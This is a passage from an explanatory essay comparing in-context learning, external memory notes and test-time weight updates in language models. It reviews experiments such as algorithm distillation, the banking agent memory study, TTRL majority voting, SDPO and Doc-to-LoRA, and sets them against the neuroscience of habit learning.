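The network in the button example was trained specifically to learn from rewards. Laskin and colleagues introduced an early transformer version, algorithm distillation, in 2022. They recorded how ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms improved over many episodes and trained a transformer to predict the next action from that history. With its weights fixed, the transformer then improved on new tasks as its own history grew. Song, Moeini and colleagues point out in *Reward Is Enough* (2025) that this worked even on simple choice problems where the best options were the opposite of those in training, so the transformer hadn't just memorised the answers.

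Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, say that methods that imitate learning histories can struggle to learn from mediocre behaviour. Their version also learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, which helped most when the training data were poor.

General-purpose language models have mostly learned from text, and it is less obvious that they can use rewards in context. Song, Moeini and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 100 puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. After every step, GPT-4.1 itself rated how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, and after each attempt, a program added the attempt and these scores to the context. The instructions alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best answer in light of earlier attempts. Within 50 attempts, the model solved 90 percent of the puzzles at least once,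 compared with 49 percent when its attempts were independent. It did worse when the context held only the last three attempts or left out the rewards.

In another test, the model had to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended. It received a score for each try, and its abstracts kept getting closer to the real ones over 200 rounds, while independent attempts soon stopped improving. This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that a reward can guide a model to something it didn't already know.

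Rewards in context helped less when the model reasoned at length. On problems from a university-run mathematics tournament, they raised Qwen3-32B's score from 9 to 33 percent without a long chain of thought, and from 52 to 60 percent with one. In the latter case, the model did equally well when it wrote reflections on its mistakes instead. On another competition, it scored 83 percent with repeated self-correction and 80 percent with rewards.

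A year later, in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested the rewards more strictly by falsifying them. They had a model with 9 billion weights solve programming problems repeatedly, with up to ten earlier attempts in context. Each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. In some runs they reversed the rewards, so that the best programs appeared to be the worst, and in others they used random rewards or none. The model improved in every case, and true rewards helped only slightly more than reversed ones. The results were broadly the same in simulated science experiments.

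The researchers also gave six models fixed sets of five attempts. Out of 360 model-problem pairs, seeing the attempts helped in 147, but true rewards beat both random and reversed rewards in only 14.

The models seemed mostly to copy the stored attempts. Without any history, 16 percent of the 9-billion-weight model's programs happened to match one of the ten attempts. With the attempts in context but no rewards, the share rose to 34 percent. Labelling every attempt a failure reduced it only to about 27 percent, and an instruction to try something meaningfully different left it at about 30 percent. The best attempt's position in the list mattered more than its reward. The model reproduced that attempt in 3 percent of programs under normal conditions and in 13 percent when it came last.

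A record of failed attempts can lead a model to repeat them, which is a serious problem for exploration. Song, Moeini and colleagues note that in earlier studies of choice problems, language models often needed outside help to explore and still did worse than standard algorithms. Wang and colleagues' small fixed-weight network performed about as well as such algorithms in 2018, so the weakness probably comes from how language models are trained, not from their fixed weights.

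The two studies can both be right. Song, Moeini and colleagues removed rewards or set them to zero, but didn't reverse them. They also used GPT-4.1 for their main puzzle test, with a longer history and a score for each step, whereas Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models, none with more than 100 billion weights. The evidence so far suggests that some language models can learn from a numerical reward in context, but that most of the improvement often comes from seeing earlier attempts at the same problem. Today's largest models may use rewards better.

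These results also bear on the older idea that in-context learning imitates training. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2022 that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, on the examples in its context. Their argument shows what a transformer could do on simple problems. But reversing the rewards in GRPO would reverse the direction of the weight update, whereas reversing them in context made little difference in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. Russin and colleagues' transformers also learned better from blocked examples when learning in context, but from interleaved examples when learning through weight updates. A language model may still do some computation that resembles gradient descent, but it often doesn't behave like a network in training.

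### Errors that never reach the weights

A context window gives a model much of the fast adjustment that a brain makes within an episode. The model can pick up a rule from nine examples, follow a correction in its next reply, and keep far more in view than a person can. But a released model can't also learn by changing its weights, as Russin and colleagues' transformer did. When that transformer failed on the rotated grid, its errors changed its weights, and it slowly learned the task. A model with fixed weights can fail on the same kind of task in a thousand conversations and start the next one no better prepared. Saved notes can bring facts and advice back into the context, but they don't make the model better at using that information.

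People seem to have some protection against this. The participants who struggled with five images at once were slow, but the struggle helped them remember the answers better. A model with fixed weights gets no such benefit from working through a long, difficult problem.

Letting the weights change during use would not by itself make a correction last. Once the correction is in the context, the model makes few further errors, so ordinary training would change its weights very little. A developer would have to train the model to give the corrected answer without seeing the correction.

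## Whether notes and long contexts can replace changing weights

Software can carry a lesson from one session to the next by saving a note and putting it into a later context window. Developers often build this into agents, which are language models that use tools to do tasks over many steps. Suppose a bank's agent has just given a customer the wrong credit card.

1. The software records the attempt, including the conversation and every action the agent took.
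2. Once the outcome is known, the model reads this record and extracts a lesson, such as "When a frequent traveller refuses to pay an annual fee, offer card B."
3. The software stores the lesson outside the network, with a title and a description to search by.
4. In a later session, the agent searches the store, and the software copies the best matches into the context window.
5. The model acts on the lesson, or fails to.

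The weights stay the same throughout. The loop can fail at any step, because the lesson may be wrong, the search may miss it, or the model may apply it to the wrong customer.

### Four tries at each banking task

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much such a loop helps. All three work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. Their agents handled 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a customer played by another language model. An attempt succeeded only if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. The agents didn't know the bank's rules in advance and had to search about 700 policy documents for them.

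Each agent tried every task four times and finished a full round of tasks before starting the next. The baseline agent could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second agent found out after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own notes. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not guess at the right answer. A third agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

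| Model | Notes available | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's, from corrections | 28.9% | 51 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |
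| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's, from corrections | 31.4% | 46 of 97 |

The notes helped. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. But Mistral Large never solved 65 tasks, even though it received the right actions after every failure. Storing the right actions was often not enough, whether because the search didn't find them or because the model couldn't carry them out.

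Mistral Large also failed to repeat many of its successes. After solving a task with the help of corrections, it solved the task again on the next try 65 percent of the time. The baseline agent, which had no memory, did so 61 percent of the time, because some tasks were easy for it. The agent with notes from verdicts did so 88 percent of the time, but it had solved far fewer tasks.

The most important limitation is that lessons from one task didn't noticeably help with another. By the time an agent reached the last tasks in the first round, its store already held lessons from most of the others, yet first-round success was about the same as without notes. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own decisive rule. They may be right, but as far as anyone can tell, the agents got better only at cases they had already seen, not at banking in general.

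Tablan and colleagues argue that the store was more than a cache of answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and each model could use the other's notes. However, the second model was tested on the same 97 tasks, so its use of the notes shows that they were clear but not that they applied more widely. The researchers also ran each condition only once, with feedback that was never wrong, whereas a real bank's feedback would sometimes be late, missing or mistaken.

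### Facts without habits, and habits without facts

Research on patients with amnesia suggests that comparing a language model to an amnesiac who relies on a diary, as people often do, overrates the model.

*A neostriatal habit learning system in humans* (Knowlton, Mangels and Squire, 1996) describes two groups of patients who learned to predict which of two outcomes would follow a combination of cues. In the best-known version of this task, according to *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding*, the cues are tarot cards and the outcomes are rain and sunshine. Each card predicts the weather only some of the time, so remembering a particular trial helps little. People improve gradually from feedback.

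The patients with amnesia learned the task normally but remembered very little about the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatum's dopamine supply, remembered the session but failed to learn the task. In an earlier experiment by Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, reported in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, amnesic patients improved from 50 to about 65 percent correct, at the same rate as healthy people.

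An agent with notes and fixed weights is therefore more like the patients with Parkinson's disease than those with amnesia. It can look up what happened, but practice doesn't gradually improve its skill. Someone with amnesia could get better at a job without remembering having done it, but a model with fixed weights can't.

Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004), in *Cortico-striatal contributions to feedback-based learning*, tested whether the learning problem in Parkinson's disease is specific to learning from feedback. Participants learned to predict from a Mr Potato Head toy's features whether its ice cream was vanilla or chocolate. A toy with a hat, for example, had vanilla 80 percent of the time. Some participants guessed and then saw the right flavour. Others saw each toy already holding its ice cream and took a test afterwards. Patients did worse than healthy people when they learned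 by guessing, but about as well when they learned by watching.

After leaving out people who never reached 60 percent correct, the researchers compared only 8 patients with 10 healthy people on the guessing version, and 11 patients with 9 healthy people on the watching version. All the patients were taking levodopa, which could itself have affected their learning. The watching version removed the decision, the key press and the reward all at once, so the study can't separate their effects.

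Mistral Large also learned more from seeing the correct answer than from being told only "right" or "wrong", but for a different reason. The correct answer gave the agent much more information. In the ice cream task, both groups saw the correct flavour on every trial, so the patients' difficulty was in how they learned from it.

The comparison with Parkinson's disease also fails in other ways. An agent could do very well at the ice cream task by keeping a tally of flavours for each hat and moustache. Its notes would replace the habit completely, whereas the patients did poorly even when they remembered the cues. Learning by watching also changes patients' brains, probably in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memories of facts and events, while the agent's notes have no effect on its network until a search retrieves them. *Asking the right questions* cautions that a task one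 memory system can handle alone after brain damage may involve both systems in a healthy brain.

Notes work best when a lesson fits into words or numbers. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has given an example where it doesn't, in which a saxophone teacher lets each student make one attempt, sends them away at the first mistake, and writes instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became.

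### The case that context can't replace learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that no system of notes or long contexts can replace changing weights. His argument is about building new ways of thinking on top of earlier ones, as people do in the twenty years between being a teenager and being a leading expert, which is a much harder problem than keeping track of information.

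One of Byrnes's thought experiments involves a deep Q network, a neural network that learns video games by trial and error. It starts with random weights, estimates how much reward each move will bring, and adjusts its weights when the estimates are wrong. A developer trains a transformer to predict the network's next move as the network learns the game Breakout over a million steps. The developer then fixes the transformer's weights and lets it play.

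The transformer may play about as well as the network it watched, but Byrnes predicts that it wouldn't keep improving over the next ten million moves, even with every move in its context window. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could work out the network's learning rule and run it. But a real transformer would have to use temporary activity to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes that each build on the last. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where such a process leads is to run it and let the weights change.

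The small fixed-weight network that Wang and colleagues trained on two-choice problems did carry out a learning rule in its activity, but that rule only had to track which option was giving more reward. Byrnes also doubts that the experiments on algorithm distillation show real learning. In Byrnes's view, the transformer would have to discover better strategies than any in the histories it was trained on.

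Part of the argument rests on the limited serial depth of transformers. A transformer produces each token by passing information through its layers in order, and during that pass nothing from a later layer can reach an earlier one. A model with 100 layers therefore has roughly 100 steps in which one idea can build on another. This limit matters little for concepts the model already knows, because training has built them into the weights.

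Byrnes imagines removing every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, putting several textbooks on the subject in its context window, and asking questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. Sentences about any of these would be gibberish to the model, and rereading them wouldn't help because its weights would stay the same. A person would also find the books unintelligible at first, but after some weeks of study the same sentences would make sense because her brain had changed. Having her own finished notes from the start wouldn't have saved her much of that work.

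### What generated text can add

Critics of this argument point out that a reasoning model can spread its work over many passes. When it writes a token, the first layer of the next pass can use something that the last layer worked out. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, a chain of reasoning could in principle have a million steps. Each token, chosen from a vocabulary of about 130,000, conveys at most 17 bits to the next pass, but a paragraph can convey much more.

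To avoid repeating work, the model also stores intermediate results from each layer for every earlier token, and later tokens can draw on them. For the next token, these stored results can act much like a change in the weights. If the model has written a good explanation of matrices, the results stored at the end of that explanation might represent the concept in a form that later passes can use immediately. But each layer can read only what the same layer stored earlier, so the early layers of a new pass can't use the rich results that late layers computed, except through the text.

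Reinforcement learning might help with this by rewarding a model for writing explanations that its own early layers can use, for noticing when an explanation hasn't worked, and for trying a different one.

Byrnes replies that the model's own notes are just like more textbook material. He argues that if the model can't make sense of eigenvectors in a single pass, it won't understand its notes about them either, and he doesn't think any text could solve this. The critic who made most of these points accepts that current models are bad at learning this way, and that reinforcement would be an inefficient way to teach them to do it. But the critic still thinks future models could plausibly learn this way, and doubts that automating AI research would require anything as demanding as rediscovering linear algebra.

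The depth limit applies to a single pass, but it doesn't determine whether a model that writes as it thinks can learn a subject without changing its weights. Each pass only has to process enough of the subject to produce the next useful word. Russin and colleagues' transformer could use an unfamiliar grid after nine examples, so a fixed network can learn at least simple structures from context. It is still uncertain whether it can learn a long series of concepts this way, each defined in terms of the one before.

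### How much learning does a job require?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about context. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". Amodei said that this, combined with the broad knowledge models gain in training, might be enough to get all or at least most of the way to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei gave the example of programming, where a new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context window.

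Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory, which most jobs lack. Patel's video editors spend months learning what the audience likes and which trade-offs Patel prefers. A language model may do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but Patel has found no way to help it keep improving as a human editor would.

Longer contexts would let a model hold more of this experience. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of text a day, a million-token window holds about 33 days of it, and six months of working days would need nearly four million tokens. Video would need far more. Amodei sees longer contexts as an engineering problem in which developers have to train models on them and find enough memory to store the intermediate results. Models may perform worse with very long contexts partly because they were trained on shorter ones.

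The pace of growth in context lengths is disputed. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts it at 30-fold a year. Patel told Amodei that context lengths had risen from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had then stayed in roughly the same range. A current flagship Claude model has a context of a million tokens, about eight times 128,000, which is a useful increase but represents much slower growth than Epoch AI's trend.

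Amodei doesn't claim that context makes other methods unnecessary. Anthropic is also working on models that learn on the job, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving this within a year or two. Patel was less hopeful, writing in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and unlikely to be solved in the next few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In the February interview, Patel still doubted that AI would transform the world without it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but as of December 2026, developers still usually leave the weights of released models fixed.

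In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that data from humans will not take AI far enough, and that agents should learn from their own long streams of experience, with rewards from the world and not just from human judgement. Such an agent could pursue a goal for years and keep adapting, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. When Patel raised Sutton's view, Amodei called it an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

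These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different amounts of learning. Amodei could be right that context is enough for most office work, which mainly uses existing concepts, while Byrnes is right that context wouldn't be enough for a century of new science.

### Old training data and new mathematics

The best test of Byrnes's linear-algebra prediction would be to train a model only on text from before a cutoff date, such as 1840, and then give it later textbooks. Nobody had done this when Byrnes made the prediction. So little text survives from before 1840 that the model might fail for lack of general ability, which would make a failure less informative than a clear success. Removing linear algebra from a modern collection would leave more text, but it would be easy to miss some because matrices also appear in physics, statistics and computer graphics.

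Ordinary models have cutoff dates too, and they can use information from after them. In Song, Moeini and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 used scores in its context to write increasingly accurate abstracts for papers it couldn't have seen in training. But most new papers combine familiar concepts. The banking tasks also depended on unfamiliar rules, and Tablan and colleagues note that the best models solved only about 40 percent of the tasks even when the prompt included the crucial documents. This suggests that models may not reliably use what is in their context, though learning banking rules is not the same as learning a new way of thinking.

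Mathematics is a more demanding test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, as he says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

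In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

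Neither company appears to have said whether the weights changed during this work. The single prompts suggest that OpenAI's model did much of its thinking in context, but they don't rule out undisclosed training during the work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained while it worked on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, using variations of those problems. The Riemann proof is even harder to interpret because Alpöge, whose brain was learning throughout, was one of the two collaborators.

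The results show that AI can go far beyond repeating known mathematics, but they don't show whether it formed new concepts, because a new proof can still combine existing ideas in a way nobody had tried. Some of the year's other results relied on known methods. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) traces the technique to work by Noam Elkies in 2006.

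Lean proofs could help answer the question, because they state every definition explicitly. Mathematicians could look for new definitions that much of the proof depends on and that turn out to be useful elsewhere. Researchers could then give one of those definitions in context to an older model with fixed weights and see whether the model can use it to prove anything new. If Claude's weights stayed fixed while it built up several layers of such concepts, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes. If Anthropic was training Claude on the problem as it worked, the proof would be an example of the kind of learning that Byrnes considers necessary.

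## Methods that change a model's weights during use

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights on the current input or task, to help it learn from its work. Machine learning normally separates training from testing, but human learning has no such boundary. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) give the example of commuters, who need to get to work that morning and also gain experience for later commutes.

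The methods differ in what drives the update. Some adjust the weights to predict a text better, which isn't reinforcement. Others reinforce attempts that earn a high score or agree with most other attempts. A third group trains the model to behave as if a piece of feedback, a lesson or a document were still in its context.

### Learning to predict the text at hand

Suppose Tandon and colleagues' model is reading a long novel about a ship called the *Marigold*.

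1. The model predicts every next token in a stretch of about 1,000 tokens.
2. The program measures the error, or loss, which for each token is −log of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the ship's name 2 percent, the loss is 3.9. At 5 percent it would be 3.0.
3. The program takes one step of gradient descent, W′ = W − η∇ℓ(W). Here W is the weights, ℓ is the average loss over the stretch and η is the learning rate. The new weights W′ make that stretch of text more probable.
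4. The model reads the next stretch with the new weights.

Attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, so the weights have to store most of what came earlier. The updates change only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network, which process each token separately. Each of these layers has a second MLP layer beside it that stays fixed, to protect what the model had already learned.

Updating an ordinary model's weights on a text during use barely helps. Tandon and colleagues therefore included these updates in training. They let the model update itself on a text, measured its loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce that loss. As in Wang and colleagues' theory of the prefrontal cortex, slow learning sets up faster learning, but here the faster learning also changes weights.

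On texts of 128,000 tokens, the model with 3 billion weights predicted slightly better than a transformer with full attention and read the text 2.7 times as fast. Much of its advantage came early in the text, some of it before the first update, so learning during use can't explain all of it. The model was poor at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens, it found the key 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention. Training was 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens. The weight changes last for one document, and the next document starts from the original weights.

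In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google propose layers that update at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the MLP layers never change during use. Their model, Hope, adds layers between these extremes, which might update every few hundred tokens, every few thousand, or more rarely. Fast layers adapt quickly but soon forget, while slow layers retain what they learn for longer and can help restore some of what the fast ones lose. The researchers tested Hope on tasks including learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and present it as a proof of concept. Hope may still forget, because even slow layers have limited capacity.

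Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with amnesia, and cite brain waves as evidence that the brain works at many speeds. Both comparisons are loose, because people with amnesia can still learn habits, and brain waves are rhythms of activity, not a measure of how often synapses change. The wide range in how long synaptic changes last is a better parallel.

Neither method uses a reward. The error measures only how surprising the text was, not the quality of any outcome. Learning to predict ten pages of bad reasoning in the context makes the model more likely to produce similar reasoning, whether or not it led to a right answer. These methods can teach a model a document's names, facts and style, and perhaps its way of arguing, but not which arguments lead to right answers.

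### Reinforcement on a single problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use a reward to train the model only on the problem it has to solve. One problem was to write a fast program for an operation in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The reward was higher for faster programs and zero for programs with wrong output.

At each step, the software picked eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions, favouring good ones and ones it had rarely tried to improve. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made 64 attempts from each starting point, and the software then updated a LoRA adapter. Fifty steps cost about $500.

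Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but here only the best program matters. The algorithm therefore gives each attempt this advantage, apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

advantage = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group) − 1

R is the reward, and β determines how strongly the best attempts dominate. For three attempts and a β of 2, the effect is:

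| Reward | Reward minus the group's average | Advantage under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 3 | +1 | +1.60 |

An average attempt now counts as a failure. The actual method adjusts β for each starting solution, because a fixed value was either too strong early or too weak later.

The best program took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in an earlier competition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed, timing them on their own equipment:

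| Weights | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | 1,203 |
| Fixed | Yes | 2,061 |
| Trained | No | 5,274 |
| Fixed | No | 5,352 |

The store of solutions made a larger difference than changing the weights, which helped little unless attempts could build on one another. On a problem in number theory, the method lowered an upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, a record at the time, but 25,600 independent attempts with fixed weights had already reached 0.380906.

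The training seems to change how the model approaches a problem. On a related mathematical problem, early attempts adjusted a solution by gradient descent, later ones mostly used linear programming, and the last concentrated on the few constraints that mattered most. Some of this shift could have come from the stored solutions rather than the training. The method needs a score that improves by degrees, so it can't yet handle problems where an answer is either right or wrong.

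The solution is the lasting result, and the adapted model has no further use. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the model's average attempt can be poor as long as one attempt sets a record. A person who spent weeks on such a problem would probably apply some of what they learned to the next one.

### When the majority decides what is right

For questions that have no automatic check, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores answers by vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the weights using 32 of the attempts.

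A model with 7 billion weights improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 after training without any correct answers. It trained repeatedly on the same problems that the researchers used to test it, which is very different from attempting each problem once. But its single attempts became more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so it did more than copy its early votes. It also improved on other mathematics benchmarks, so some of the change carried over beyond the problems it trained on.

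At the start of training on AIME, the majority vote was right only 37 percent of the time, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the majority answer even when it was wrong, and they correctly earned a reward of 0.

This figure overstates the quality of the rewards. Suppose a model tries 16 times to add the first hundred odd numbers. Three attempts give 10,200, one gives the correct 10,000, and the other twelve each give a different wrong answer. The rewards are right for those twelve attempts, 75 percent of the total. But the algorithm reinforces only the wrong answer 10,200 and makes the correct one less likely.

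A shared error is worse. Suppose seven attempts start from 3 instead of 1 and give 10,200, five give 10,000, and four give other answers. Under GRPO, each attempt that made the popular mistake has an advantage of +1.13, and each correct attempt has −0.88. If every round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the error soon takes over:

| Round | Share answering 10,200 | Share answering 10,000 |
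|---|---|---|
| Start | 44% | 31% |
| 1 | 61% | 22% |
| 2 | 76% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 8% |

The doubling is invented, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains votes with each round. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that the majority can reflect a systematic bias, and that a simple vote discards anything useful in the minority's attempts.

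Taking more votes reduces the chance that an unusual sample decides the result, but it doesn't correct a bias in the model. If the model favours 10,200, that answer will still win a vote of a thousand attempts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that such a bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

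Voting therefore works best when the model is already right more often than it makes any particular mistake. In Zuo and colleagues' tests of a smaller model, it added 45 points on the easiest fifth of a benchmark's difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that all rewards that a model generates for itself amplify its existing preferences. Training on these rewards eventually makes performance collapse, whatever the settings, although they remain useful for drawing out existing knowledge during use. Majority voting reinforces ways of reasoning that lead to the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

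### Learning from feedback in words

Self-distillation can move a correction from a model's context into its weights. It trains the model to make the same predictions without the correction in its context as it makes with it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a reinforcement learning method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO).

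In one example, a user asks for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n."

1. The program puts the feedback into the context of a second copy of the model, the self-teacher.
2. The self-teacher doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how probable each token of the original answer is in light of the feedback.
3. Each token gets the advantage log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback).
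4. The algorithm updates the weights so that the model gives more probability to what the self-teacher favours, without the feedback in view.

As a made-up example, suppose the probability of "+ 1" falls from 90 to 10 percent once the feedback is in context. Its advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The probability of "range" doesn't change, so its advantage is zero. GRPO would have given both the same negative advantage, and a dopamine signal doesn't identify the mistake either.

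SDPO can also learn before any attempt succeeds, because the error messages from failed attempts are informative. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine very hard programming questions, updating the weights after every 16 attempts. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 41.5 percent for independent attempts. On most questions, the self-teacher couldn't initially solve the problem even with the feedback, but its judgement of individual tokens was still good enough to help.

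SDPO depends on how well the model uses feedback in context. It did worse than GRPO with a small model of 1.5 billion weights, and misleading feedback could prevent it from learning. Training also became unstable if the self-teacher changed as quickly as the model it taught, so the researchers made the teacher change more slowly. SDPO can change how a model reasons, and in separate training runs it produced much shorter reasoning than GRPO. But the test on hard questions measured only whether the model solved each question, not whether it then did better on the next one.

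### Lessons that outlast the task

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to make lasting changes to a model. The model plays a text-based game without knowing the rules, receives descriptions of what happened, and writes down general lessons. The researchers then train it to respond, without the lessons, as a frozen copy does with the lessons in its context. The updated model plays again, and the cycle repeats. The training uses no score or reward.

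In the game Frozen Lake, the player must cross a small grid without falling into holes. On new maps, a model with 1.7 billion weights succeeded 7.3 percent of the time. With its lessons in context it succeeded 23.8 percent of the time, and after training on them it reached 31.1 percent without them in context. By the third round, its responses were about 70 percent of their original length, which suggests that training had changed how it worked out a move as well as what it knew about the rules. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, another model improved from 7.5 to 21.4 percent.

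The quality of the lessons matters a great deal. Training on raw transcripts of Sokoban games gave only 7.8 percent. On Frozen Lake, the small model reached 22.7 percent with a larger model's lessons, less than it did with its own. But in Tablan and colleagues' banking tasks, a stronger model's notes helped more, perhaps because applying them to familiar cases took less skill.

Dong and colleagues' lessons helped on maps the model had never seen, so they are stronger evidence of general learning than the banking notes. But all the maps came from the same simple game, and each round of training used at least 1,280 samples of play. Because there was no reward to check the lessons against, training could also build a wrong lesson into the weights. The researchers present the method as a way to learn from deployment, but real deployment would involve far more varied tasks and feedback.

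### A memory for each problem

*Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi, 2026) describes a method that keeps what the model learns from each problem separate. After the model answers a question, the method trains 20 added vectors on that question, using GRPO with eight attempts per step and a majority vote as the reward. The vectors act like extra words at the start of the input, but they don't correspond to real words. After ten updates, the method stores the vectors, and it retrieves them when a similar question comes up.

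The model's own weights never change. Each memory has about 80,000 trained numbers, or 0.001 percent as many as the 8 billion weights in the Llama model used in the experiment. The model received 500 mathematics problems one at a time and answered each before learning from it. Its accuracy was 51.4 percent with memories and 45 percent without them. Stored examples of its earlier written reasoning raised accuracy only to 46.3 percent.

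The memories inherit the weakness of majority voting. In tests on competition problems, when the best memories changed whether an answer was correct, about a fifth of those changes were from right to wrong. A separate verifier model therefore chooses between the answers with and without a memory when they disagree. Dorovatas and colleagues haven't worked out how to predict which problems will produce good memories, or how to merge and discard old ones.

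These memories can affect how the model reasons, because training rewards whole attempts. They also helped when the researchers carried them from one competition to another. However, all the tests were in mathematics.

### Writing a document into an adapter

A network can also learn to produce weight changes directly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads a document once and generates a LoRA adapter, which lets the language model answer questions about the document without having it in context. The hypernetwork learns this beforehand from many examples, so a new document needs no further training. For long documents, it processes the text in chunks and produces a larger adapter.

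The adapters let a model find hidden details almost perfectly in documents up to four times as long as its maximum context. Tandon and colleagues' model did far worse, though on different tests. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to a model with 284 billion weights. With documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model's top prediction for the next token was right 84.9 percent of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. The test supplied the correct text before each prediction, so it doesn't show that the model could recite or apply a document unaided. A newer generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) still does worse than a model with the whole document in context.

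An adapter lasts as long as someone keeps it, and removing it leaves the original model unchanged. But it mainly changes what the model knows. No reward strengthens useful ways of thinking, and generating an adapter in one pass wouldn't obviously answer Byrnes's objection about subjects in which each concept builds on the last. *vSFT* (2026) brings the approach closer to learning from experience by repeatedly generating adapters from a supervisor's spoken or written comments on an agent's work.

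### Comparison with the striatum

On the five properties of a learning mechanism, the methods compare with the striatum as follows:

| Mechanism | Trigger | Delay | What changes | How long it lasts | Whose experience it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
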